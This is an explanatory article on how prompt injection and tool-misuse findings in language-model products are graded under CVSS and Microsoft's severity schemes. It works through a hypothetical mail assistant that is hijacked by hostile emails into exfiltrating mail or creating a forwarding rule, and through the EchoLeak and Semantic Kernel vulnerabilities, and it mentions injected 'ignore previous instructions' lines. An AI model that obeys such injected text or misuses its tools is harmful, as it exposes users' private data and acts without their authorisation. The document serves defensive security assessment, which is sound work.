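# Severity Grades for AI Security Findings: How Prompt Injection and Tool Misuse Are Rated Critical, High, Medium or Low

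## What does a severity grade say, and what is being graded in a language-model system?

A severity grade is a label, usually critical, high, medium or low, for how much harm exploiting a security flaw would cause and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Software makers and security teams use these grades to decide which flaws to fix first and which must be fixed before release. In recent years they have had to grade flaws in products built on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece and that can now also send mail, search files and run code for a user. Such a flaw can exist without any faulty code, for example when a model follows an instruction written by an outsider and sends private data to a stranger.

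A severity grade applies to a finding, which is a reported way of making a system behave insecurely, whether or not the system's maker has accepted it as a vulnerability.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

According to Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System*, attackers mostly exploit flaws that have a patch the customer has not yet installed. A severity grade helps the customer choose which flaws to patch first. Microsoft grades each flaw by the worst outcome that exploiting it could theoretically have. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit organisation FIRST, turns a set of metrics into a score from 0 to 10. Under its version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the basic score assumes only a "reasonable" worst case, and analysts should count only a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can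 achieve. The difference matters for language models because there is hardly any limit to the worst thing a model could theoretically write or do.

Microsoft rates the likelihood of an attack separately from severity, using an Exploitability Index that estimates how likely working exploit code is to appear within thirty days of an update. FIRST makes a similar distinction. Its Base score covers the flaw's intrinsic properties. Threat metrics then adjust the score for whether exploit code is available or already used by attackers. Environmental metrics adjust it for a particular organisation's protections and the value of the system there. Only that organisation can supply the Environmental metrics, and public databases typically publish the Base score alone.

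Risk is severity combined with the likelihood of attack and the value of what is exposed in a particular organisation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against assessing risk from the Base score alone, and describes the score with threat and environment added as "much closer" to risk. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Barlow's *Beyond CVSS* (2026), an article for the bug-bounty firm Intigriti, compares a bank and an entertainment app that have the same flaw and the same CVSS score but would suffer very different damage. Barlow describes this as a difference in severity, but under the stricter definition it is a difference in risk.

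Priority is the order in which an organisation fixes flaws. FIRST lists several factors outside CVSS that affect priority: legal requirements, the number of customers affected, financial loss, danger to life or property, and reputation. A team may sensibly fix a medium flaw before a critical one if the critical flaw is in a system due to be shut down within days.

A high grade can also reflect missing information. When a vendor announces a vulnerability without details, NVD assumes the worst case and scores it 10.0.

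### The four bands

CVSS groups its scores into four bands and labels a score of 0.0 "none". Microsoft uses its own four words, which follow the same order.

| CVSS band | Score | Microsoft's word | Microsoft's general definition | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | Low | The affected component's characteristics comprehensively mitigate the impact | Evaluate whether to install the update |
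| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | Moderate | Factors such as a required login or an unusual configuration significantly mitigate the impact | Consider installing it |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | Important | An attacker could compromise user data or processing resources | Install at the earliest opportunity |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | Critical | An attacker could run code without user interaction | Install immediately |

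The score range for each grade is the same in CVSS 3.x and 4.0. Version 2.0 had no critical band, and its "high" ran from 7.0 to 10.0, so a flaw rated high in an old record may count as critical now.

The limits of the severity bands rest on judgement, and there is no natural break between 8.9 and 9.0. FIRST explains that, for version 4.0, experts compared 270 groups of metric combinations and a ranking algorithm borrowed from chess put the groups in order. Five of the more than thirty members of the CVSS working group then marked where one band should end and the next begin, and the group took the average. It kept the old score ranges for continuity.

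Microsoft's severity ratings follow the same order as the score bands, but their definitions contain no scores. Its general definition of Critical depends on code execution, which may not occur when a model follows an instruction in an email. For AI products, Microsoft therefore has a separate bug bar, a published table that assigns a severity to each kind of security consequence.

### One stream for instructions and data

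Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because a language model receives its input as a single stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The stream begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request follows, along with the earlier conversation and whatever the model has fetched through its tools, such as web pages, documents or emails.

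Developers label the parts of a model's input with role tags, which are supposed to set their priority. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model may use content from a tool as information but should never follow instructions in it. Developers train models to respect this order, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. The same network layers process trusted and untrusted text, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) finds no hard architectural boundary between the two.

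Older technology had a related problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the industry ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the field's contents as a command.

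David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Developers can enforce a separation between commands and data in a database because the engine handles the two differently, but a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings make attacks more difficult but don't create a hard boundary.

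It is not known whether anyone can close the gap completely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model converts instructions and data into the same numerical space and nothing enforces a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it shows only that prevention cannot be guaranteed, and does not establish how often a given attack works. David C, more cautiously, sees a good chance that no one will ever properly mitigate the problem. Either way, if every current model is susceptible to some degree, susceptibility alone cannot separate a serious finding from a trivial one.

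### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose user tells it to ignore its directions and print a taunt instead. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads, and the attacker needs no access to the system. David C's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

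Direct and indirect injection differ in whose access the attacker uses. A direct attacker is already a user and normally starts with a user's rights, while an indirect attacker uses the rights of the person whose assistant reads the injected text. Security engineers call the indirect pattern a confused deputy, in which a component with privileges makes a request on behalf of someone without them. Direct injection can still expose other people's data. Barlow describes a customer-service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders, which an injected prompt could cause to return another customer's order.

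### Technique and consequence

Injection is a technique, and several steps separate it from any harm. First, hostile text has to be present in the input. Second, the model has to follow that text over its developer or user, which is called instruction override. Third, following the text has to have some consequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses the difference between the first two steps, since a detector may correctly report an injection in an email that the model went on to ignore.

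Perez and Ribeiro made an early division of attackers' goals into two types. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports these as goal hijacking, which corresponds to instruction override, and prompt leaking, which is the extraction of the system prompt. Once products gave models access to private data and tools, attacks could also have two more serious consequences. These are data exposure, where private information reaches someone who has no right to it, and unauthorised action. Unauthorised action by an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools with some independence, is called tool misuse. The agent may, for example, use a legitimate tool that works as designed to delete a file or change a setting when neither the user nor the operator authorised it to.

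The harm an injection can do therefore depends largely on what the developer has connected to the model. The same hostile sentence might spoil a summary in one product but empty a mailbox in another. David C says the upper limit is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

Microsoft's rules judge prompt injection by its effect. In August 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* stated that the ability to inject a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability", and set the threshold at a substantial change in the model's behaviour. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's table is stricter, and defines prompt injection by unintended output that results in a specific security impact. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates prompt injection as a class "Low to High", so readers learn almost nothing from the rating until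 they know what the injection achieved.

Jailbreaks should be distinguished from both prompt injection and its consequences. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give its own user help it was trained or configured to refuse. Sources differ on whether this is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks in language-model applications, says it is, while IBM treats the two as different techniques. Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks that work by imitating a more privileged role as injections, but consider jailbreaking the broader practice.

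The narrower usage serves grading better because injections and jailbreaks cause harm in different ways. An injection is a means of attack, so the grader has to consider what it led to. Barlow points out that the goal of a jailbreak is the prohibited output itself. If a model writes hateful text on request, it hasn't leaked private data or used a tool without permission. The harm depends on what the text contains and who sees or uses it, which is why jailbreaks have their own scales.

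### A mail assistant and five findings

The schemes are easiest to compare on one product, here an imaginary mail assistant that reads a user's inbox, searches the user's files, shows links and images in its answers, and sends mail. It uses the user's account and permissions, so it can also change the mailbox's settings. Five findings against it, V1 to V5, cover the main consequences.

| Variant | Who attacks, and how | What the victim does | Result |
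|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | An outsider, with a hostile email | Uses the assistant as usual | The wording of a summary changes |
| V2 | The user, by typing to the assistant | Nothing | The assistant reveals its system prompt |
| V3 | An outsider, with a hostile email | Uses the assistant as usual | The assistant sends private mail to the attacker |
| V4 | An outsider, with a hostile email | Clicks a link | Private mail reaches the attacker |
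| V5 | An outsider, with a hostile email | Uses the assistant as usual | The assistant creates a rule that forwards the user's mail |

V1 involves only instruction override. The assistant shows the user text shaped by the attacker, and any further damage depends on what the user does next. A clumsy joke in the summary is a nuisance, but a false warning that sends the user to a phishing site could do much more harm.

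V2 is the only direct injection of the five and the only one in which the user is the attacker. The information it exposes depends on what the developer wrote in the system prompt. 0DIN mentions strategic intentions and proprietary methods, but many prompts may contain little more than instructions about tone.

In V3 the attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hostile message along with the others and follows its instructions, collecting private correspondence from the inbox and sending it to the attacker's address. Security researchers call this zero-click because the victim has done nothing beyond ordinary use, which includes asking for the summary.

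V4 begins the same way and causes the same loss, but the assistant puts the private text in a link's web address, and the attacker receives it only if the user clicks. How much that click should count is a matter of convention, and conventions can differ even within one company. Microsoft's table for Windows lists clicking a link in an email among the normal, simple actions that are not "extensive" interaction, while its table for AI systems distinguishes between no click and one or more.

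V5 is an unauthorised action. The forwarding rule is an ordinary mailbox feature, and the assistant creates it using the user's own access rights. Unlike the single theft in V3, the rule keeps sending out new mail after the conversation ends, without further action by the model.

V3 and V5 both require an assistant that keeps its powerful tools while it reads mail from strangers. David C relays a design principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant built this way could still produce the altered summary in V1, but it could not send the mail or create the rule.

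None of the five descriptions specifies whose mailbox it is. V3 is the same finding with the same severity whether the account belongs to a hospital's records office or is full of newsletters, but the risk is far greater for the hospital.

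## How does the Common Vulnerability Scoring System grade a prompt injection?

A scorer grades a flaw with CVSS by choosing a value for each metric. FIRST published version 3.1 in 2019, as Help Net Security's *CVSS 3.1* (2019) reported that July, and version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. All the published scores discussed below use version 3.1, whose formula a reader can work through by hand. The example is V3, the hostile email that makes the mail assistant send private correspondence to an attacker.

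### How the attacker gets in

Under the version 3.1 specification from FIRST, the scorer assumes the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the system's general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer assumes that configuration too. The scorer therefore rates V3 for an assistant that can both read mail from strangers and send mail, even if an organisation has switched off sending. That organisation can lower the score for itself with the Environmental metrics.

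Four metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Attack Vector records how far away an attacker can be, and its values are Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. V3 is a Network attack because anyone on the internet can send the email.

Attack Complexity covers conditions beyond the attacker's control. It is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success first takes a measurable amount of preparation or effort against the particular target. This metric is hard to apply to language models because they do not always respond to the same text in the same way. Attack Complexity is Low in the score below, which assumes that V3 works reliably.

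Privileges Required is None for V3, since the sender needs no account on the victim's system. For V2, in which a user extracts the system prompt, the value depends on who can become a user. An assistant that only employees can open would normally get Low. If anyone can register, None is easier to defend. Version 4.0 states that self-service accounts generally don't count as a privilege requirement when attackers can create them as part of the attack.

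In version 3.1, User Interaction is either None, meaning that the attack works without any action by a user, or Required, meaning that a user has to do something first. V4 is clearly Required because the victim has to click a link. V3 is harder to place because the assistant reads the hostile email only after the user asks for a summary. Security researchers would call it zero-click, but asking is an action, so a literal reading of FIRST's definition gives Required. A scorer could still argue for None because the user does nothing unusual and never has to deal with the attacker's message. Microsoft chose None for EchoLeak, a real flaw with a similar outcome, and the calculation below also uses None.

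### What the attacker gains

The impact metrics cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with the values High, Low and None.

Confidentiality is High if the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or obtains only part of it and the disclosure has a direct and serious impact. It is Low if the loss is limited or the attacker cannot control which information comes out. In V3 the attacker can tell the assistant what to look for, which supports High. An attack that leaked only a few words from whichever message the assistant read next would be closer to Low.

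Integrity concerns whether information remains trustworthy. V3 does not change the stored mail, but the assistant sends a message that the user neither wrote nor approved, so Low is a reasonable value. Another scorer could choose None, reasoning that the outgoing message is only the means of theft.

Availability is None, because the assistant and the mailbox both keep working.

The Base score covers only what follows most directly and predictably from an attack. Stolen mail might contain a password-reset link that the thief could use to enter the victim's bank account. The score leaves out that loss, however serious, because it depends on what is in the mailbox and on further steps by the attacker.

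The remaining metric in version 3.1 is Scope, which is based on security authorities. A security authority is a mechanism, such as an application or an operating system, that controls who may use which resources. Scope is Changed if a flaw in one component affects resources under a different authority, and Unchanged otherwise. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if the database has its own access controls.

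In version 3, a scorer can argue for either value of Scope. Scope could be Changed because the flaw is in the assistant and the stolen mail is in the mail service, which existed before the assistant and serves other programs. But the assistant uses the victim's own account, and the mail service permits every request under its ordinary rules. If a single account system controls access to both the assistant and the mail service, a scorer can treat them as one authority and choose Unchanged.

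### Calculating the score

A vector string abbreviates the scorer's choices. With Scope Changed, the string for V3 starts with `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N` for the version and the ease of attack, and continues with `/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` for Scope and the three impacts. FIRST assigns a number to each value. Network is 0.85, Low complexity is 0.77, and None is 0.85 for both privileges and user interaction. A High impact is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same base formula as the specification.

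| Step | Calculation for V3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.887 |
| Combined impact | 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) | 0.6568 |
| Impact, Scope Changed | 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ | 4.717 |
| Base score | 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, rounded up | 9.3 |

If Scope is Unchanged, the impact is 6.42 times the combined impact, and the formula omits the 1.08 multiplier. In both cases, the formula caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth.

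V3 is therefore Critical, but only just. The next table changes the judgements discussed above and leaves everything else in the vector alone.

| Change to the V3 vector | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 | Critical |
| Integrity None | 8.6 | High |
| User Interaction Required | 8.2 | High |
| Scope Unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| Attack Complexity High | 7.5 | High |
| Scope Unchanged and Integrity None | 7.5 | High |
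| Confidentiality Low | 7.2 | High |

Any one of these changes removes the Critical label, but none of them brings V3 down to Medium. Two scorers who agree entirely about what happened can therefore disagree about whether the finding is Critical, though they are less likely to disagree about whether it is serious.

The formula is also less precise than its one-decimal scores suggest. According to FIRST, its working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels and then, with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula to reproduce those levels. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination it expected to be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. V3's score is at the top of that range, so the score alone doesn't show that experts would rate this combination of values Critical.

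Attack Vector can make a similar difference for coding assistants, which run on a developer's own machine and read files from many places. Suppose a developer opens a downloaded project, and hidden text in one of its files makes the assistant run the attacker's code. FIRST lists tricking a user into opening a malicious document as an example of a Local attack. With Attack Vector Local, User Interaction Required, Scope Unchanged and three High impacts, the score is 7.8. A scorer might instead reason that the assistant fetches hostile text from the internet without anyone opening a file, and choose Network for Attack Vector and None for User Interaction. That raises the score to 9.8, although the damage is the same.

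### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only obstacles whose main purpose is security, such as defences the attacker must evade or a secret the attacker must obtain separately for each target. The number of attempts no longer affects this metric. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how a system is deployed or run. FIRST's examples are a race condition, where the attacker depends on the timing of events, and an attack that requires a position on the network between the victim and the service.

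The specification leaves unclear which of a language model's safeguards count as defences to evade under the revised complexity metric. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and many products also filter incoming text. If every such measure counted, almost every successful injection would have High complexity, and the metric would hardly distinguish between them. It seems more useful to ask whether the attacker needs to adapt the attack to each target. If the same email works against every copy of the assistant, Low fits FIRST's definition. There is a stronger reason for High if a filter forces the attacker to develop a special bypass.

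User Interaction can now be None, Passive or Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a website that displays malicious content when the page loads. Active covers specific, conscious actions, such as importing a file in a particular way or accepting a security warning. These values suit assistants much better than the old choice between None and Required. In V3, the user asks an ordinary question without knowing that the hostile email affects the answer, so the interaction is Passive. In V4, the user consciously clicks a link that the attack produced, so Active is the natural choice.

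FIRST's summary of the changes, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, lists Scope as "retired". Under version 3.1, a scorer who marked Scope as Changed had to rate only the component with the worse outcome. Version 4.0 requires two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and one for any subsequent systems harmed as a result.

### Which system is vulnerable when a model misuses a mail tool?

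The mail tool in V3 works as designed, because it sends mail in response to a valid request from an account with permission to send it. The failure happens earlier, when the assistant treats a stranger's text as an instruction. The vulnerable system must therefore include the assistant, but it is still unclear whether it also includes the mailbox.

FIRST defines a system of interest as a set of computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies. A product meets this test if it serves a purpose from the consumer's point of view. If one system exists solely to serve another, as in FIRST's example of a database that only a smart speaker uses, the scorer treats the two as one.

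The mailbox in V3, unlike that database, exists independently of the assistant. The user can open it from a phone or browser, and it would keep receiving mail if the assistant disappeared. By this test, the assistant is the vulnerable system and the mail service is a subsequent system. The version 4.0 vector for V3 then has these values:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network | The attacker sends an email over the internet |
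| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low | The same text works without adaptation to each victim |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None | The attack needs no special timing or network position |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None | The attacker has no account on the system |
| User Interaction (UI) | Passive | The user asks for a summary as usual |
| Vulnerable system, confidentiality (VC) | None | The assistant reveals nothing of its own, such as its system prompt |
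| Vulnerable system, integrity (VI) | Low | The attacker alters the assistant's behaviour in one conversation |
| Vulnerable system, availability (VA) | None | The assistant keeps working |
| Subsequent system, confidentiality (SC) | High | The attacker chooses which private mail to take |
| Subsequent system, integrity (SI) | Low | The user's account sends one unauthorised message |
| Subsequent system, availability (SA) | None | The mailbox keeps working |

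The confidentiality values accurately describe a confused deputy. The system with the flaw loses no secrets, but the assistant's privileges expose information that another system holds.

A maker that sells the assistant and the mailbox as one service could draw a wider boundary and count both as the vulnerable system. The loss of the mail would then be an impact on that system, and the impact part of the vector would become `VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. The same attack may therefore receive a different score.

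Version 4.0 scores vectors from a table instead of using a single formula like version 3.1's. The calculator finds which of the 270 ranked groups a vector belongs to, takes that group's score, and subtracts a small amount according to how far the vector is below the most severe vector in the group. Moving the mailbox inside the boundary puts V3 in a different group, because damage to the vulnerable system is then rated more severe and damage to subsequent systems less severe. A scorer has to consult the table to find out which placement scores higher.

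The grouping also limits how much the new interaction values can affect the score. For a network attack that needs no privileges, Passive and Active fall into the same group, so the difference between V3 and V4 can change the score only through the small adjustment within the group. The vector shows the difference clearly, so a reader who cares about that click should look there.

### EchoLeak: one flaw with two scores

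EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and messages. According to the security firm Field Effect, an attacker could have used the underlying flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to extract chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Field Effect reports no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before disclosing it, so customers had nothing to install.

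The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces the official record, published on 11 June 2025, along with NVD's assessment. Microsoft's base vector is the version 3.1 vector worked out above for V3, which scores 9.3. NVD's vector starts with the same four values, which describe how the attacker gets in, but ends in `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` and scores 7.5. Microsoft and NVD both rate the confidentiality impact High but differ on Scope and integrity. Either difference alone would be enough to lower the rating from Critical to High.

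The record doesn't include either scorer's reasons. The only effect given in the public description is that an attacker could "disclose information over a network", which gives an outside analyst no obvious basis for an integrity impact. Microsoft knows how the product works internally and may have had grounds to include one. The disagreement over Scope is the same boundary problem as with the mail assistant, namely whether Copilot shares a security authority with the documents it reads. The public description is too short to settle this.

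The score a security team sees for EchoLeak may depend on where it looks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) displays 9.3, as does *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a commercial vulnerability tracker, displays 7.5. A team that automatically escalates everything marked Critical would escalate EchoLeak if it used either of the first two pages, but not if it used Intruder's. INCIBE lists the version 4.0 severity as "Pending analysis", so its page has no newer score to resolve the difference.

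Microsoft's full vector also contains three Temporal metrics, the version 3.1 predecessors of the Threat metrics. They record that no exploit code was known, an official fix existed and Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. For these values, FIRST's formula multiplies the Base score of 9.3 by 0.91, 0.95 and 1. The result is 8.1, which puts even Microsoft's assessment in the High band.

Microsoft's score for EchoLeak stayed at 9.3, but other parts of the record changed after publication. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assesses vulnerabilities for SSVC, a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025, according to OpenCVE's history, and "total" on 14 June, according to GCVE. In February 2026, the flaw's weakness class also changed from command injection to the broader category of injection.

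### Semantic Kernel: from a prompt to running code

The second product is Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In a research post of 7 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws that could let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the computer hosting the agent. The researchers demonstrated one on a hotel-search agent, where a single prompt started the host's calculator program.

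That flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected agents that used an in-memory data store for searches. A value that the model passed to the search function could run as code. The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, broke the separation between the sandbox where code runs and the host machine. The framework had accidentally offered the model a file-transfer function as a tool, and an attacker could use it through an injected prompt to place a file on the host that would run when a user next signed in. Microsoft fixed the first flaw in version 1.39.4 of the Python package and the second in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package.

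GitHub issued the CVE records for both flaws and scored them. Its scores appear in MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) and *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25592* shows a second score for the file-transfer flaw, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD. Microsoft (2026) published its own score for the search flaw in an advisory of 10 March. Every base vector in the table below contains `AV:N/AC:L` and `UI:N`, and the third column gives the remaining values.

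| Flaw | Scorer and date | Rest of the version 3.1 base vector | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft, 11 June 2025 | `PR:N`, `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N` | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | NVD, undated | `PR:N`, `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N` | 7.5 |
| File transfer, CVE-2026-25592 | GitHub, 6 February 2026 | `PR:L`, `S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 10 |
| File transfer, CVE-2026-25592 | NVD, undated | `PR:L`, `S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 9.9 |
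| Search, CVE-2026-26030 | GitHub, 19 February 2026 | `PR:L`, `S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 10 |
| Search, CVE-2026-26030 | Microsoft, 10 March 2026 | `PR:L`, `S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H` | 9.9 |

The scorers agree on every metric for the Semantic Kernel flaws, but their scores differ. The formula gives 9.9 for this vector, so GitHub's score of 10 doesn't match its own metrics. Readers can catch the discrepancy because FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it. Both scores fall in the Critical band, but an extra tenth of a point would move a score of 8.9 from High to Critical.

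The same vector would score 10 if Privileges Required were None, and there is a case for using that value for the search flaw. Microsoft explains in its advisory that it chose Low because any authenticated attacker could trigger the flaw. It also says that an attacker could do so "without needing to sign in" if the application exposes the function to untrusted input. Both statements can be true of different applications, because Semantic Kernel is a framework and each developer decides who can reach the agent. If the hostile text arrives in a document or an email, the attacker might not need an account. FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case across deployments, which supports None.

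The User Interaction rating for the file-transfer flaw is debatable because the injected prompt can write the file without help, but the attacker's code runs only after someone signs in. A scorer who treats code execution as the final outcome could choose Required, which lowers the score from 9.9 to 9.0, the minimum for Critical. Scope has a larger effect, because if the framework and its host counted as one authority, the original vector would score 8.8, which is High.

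GitHub classified the search flaw as code injection and the file-transfer flaw as path traversal, a long-established class in which a program fails to restrict where it reads or writes files. Neither record classifies its flaw as prompt injection. Microsoft's research post also places the fault in the framework and its tools, which trusted the values supplied by the model. Removing the file-transfer function from the model's list of tools was enough to break that attack chain. These scores therefore measure conventional software flaws that a prompt injection can reach. V3 has no such flaw, so the scorer has to grade a legitimate mail tool doing what the assistant asked.

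Microsoft also used two different severity words for the search flaw. Its March advisory rates the flaw "Important", the company's second-highest grade. The same advisory gives a Base score of 9.9 and lists exploitation as unlikely. Microsoft's May research post calls both flaws "critical". Microsoft doesn't derive its severity words from CVSS scores, though the advisory's Temporal score of 8.6 would fit "Important".

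## Why do standard scoring schemes fit these findings poorly?

Microsoft and NVD scored EchoLeak differently, but both could choose a value for every CVSS metric. Some critics doubt that the metrics suit AI findings at all. They argue that the harm depends on the deployment, that harmful text doesn't fit any of the three impact metrics (confidentiality, integrity and availability), that there is often no defect to patch, and that countless wordings exploit the same weakness. Each objection has a reasonable reply, though some replies are stronger than others. People also disagree about scores for ordinary software, so AI accounts for only part of the problem.

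### The same injection in different deployments

FIRST describes the CVSS Base score as covering qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments". The effect of a prompt injection is rarely constant in this way, because it depends on the tools the model has. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, notes the similar limitation that CVSS gives an insider threat the same severity whether a company runs a model on its own infrastructure or on someone else's.

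CVSS can take the deployment into account through its Environmental metrics. Under version 3.1, an organisation can multiply the weight of a confidentiality loss by 1.5 where secrecy is especially important, or by 0.5 where it matters little. It can also replace any Base value that doesn't fit its own set-up. Applying the formula to V3 gives these results:

| Deployment | Change to the V3 vector | Score | Band |
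|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | None | 9.3 | Critical |
| A hospital's records office | Confidentiality requirement High | 10.0 | Critical |
| A mailbox full of newsletters | Confidentiality requirement Low | 7.6 | High |
| An assistant with no way to send data out | Confidentiality None, Scope Unchanged | 5.3 | Medium |

The last score is above zero because the injected text can still alter an answer, which leaves Integrity at Low.

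CVSS scores can therefore reflect the difference between deployments, but only if the organisation knows which tools the assistant has and what data it can reach, and reassesses the score whenever either changes. Anyone who reads only the published Base score sees 9.3 in every case.

Another reply is to score the deployed product instead of the model. Microsoft did this with Copilot, whose tools and permissions it controls. This works well for a finished product, but less well for a framework such as Semantic Kernel or for a model that thousands of developers connect to different tools. The model could still be scored under FIRST's rule of assuming a reasonable worst case. But some developers will have given it powerful tools, so almost every injection would score near the top, and the scores would not help anyone rank the injections.

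### Harmful output and the three impacts

Hateful text that a model writes on request causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so CVSS has no impact to score. The harm also depends on where the text appears, and in Barlow's example it would be much greater in marketing for a children's book than on a company's internal page. CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric, but it covers predictable human injury from the exploitation of a technical vulnerability.

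Barlow's solution is to separate security findings from safety findings. Security findings concern the system's data, its capabilities and the actions it can take, and CVSS can usually score them. Safety findings concern harmful, misleading or biased results. For these, Intigriti agrees on a severity table with each customer, based on the kind of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. Intigriti has a commercial interest in the distinction because it sells this service, but it is still a useful one.

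V3, V4 and V5 are clearly security findings. V1 is harder to classify. A false warning in a summary is misleading output, which suggests a safety finding, but an outsider caused it by tampering with what the user reads, and CVSS can record that as a loss of integrity. It seems best to classify such cases by their cause, so that a finding belongs to security if an attacker makes the assistant mislead its user, and to safety if a user asks for prohibited text and receives it. Barlow's own list includes "unsafe tool use" among safety findings, even though an injected tool call is an attack on the system.

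A separate safety scale also needs raters who agree, and they may not. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate responses in tests of mental-health AI. For the severity of potential harm, the reliability of a single rater was 0.186, where 1 would mean that all variation in the ratings came from real differences between responses. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised this only to 0.406. The experts held different principles about what an AI system should do in such conversations, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. A tester and a customer can agree on a severity table that settles whose principles apply, but its grades will then be hard to compare with another customer's.

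### Flaws without a patch

A vulnerability record usually lists a faulty component and its affected versions, and customers fix the flaw by installing a corrected version. The Semantic Kernel flaws fit this pattern, but V3 has no faulty line of code to correct. The maker could retrain the model, filter incoming mail, ask the user to confirm each outgoing message or remove the sending tool. Most of these measures make the attack less likely or less harmful but leave the underlying weakness in place.

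However, a severity grade doesn't depend on whether a patch exists. The CVSS Base metrics describe how an attack works and what it damages, and version 3.1 accounts for fixes separately, in its Temporal metrics. A grader can also often identify a design defect that a developer can change, such as V3's combination of mail from strangers and an unrestricted sending tool.

This reply justifies grading the finding but doesn't establish when to close it. Suppose the maker blocks the reported email and a paraphrase works the next day. The original test now fails, but the attacker can still steal the mail. If the team closes the finding at that point, it will have fixed only the reported example, and the severity will be unchanged.

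### One weakness, countless wordings

An attacker can phrase the email in V3 in thousands of ways. If each successful wording counts as a finding, a tester with an automatic paraphrasing tool can report hundreds of critical flaws in an afternoon. *LLM in the Middle* observes a similar problem in research papers, where researchers often give different names to identical or very similar prompt ideas.

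One answer is to count weaknesses and consequences instead of wordings. A database field open to SQL injection accepts countless hostile strings, but a security team reports it as one flaw. Likewise, V3 can be one finding that covers every email that makes the assistant send out private mail. V5 would be a separate finding because its consequence is different and the maker might need to restrict a different tool. Cases in between are harder because two wordings may succeed for different reasons. A practical test is whether the same fix would stop both.

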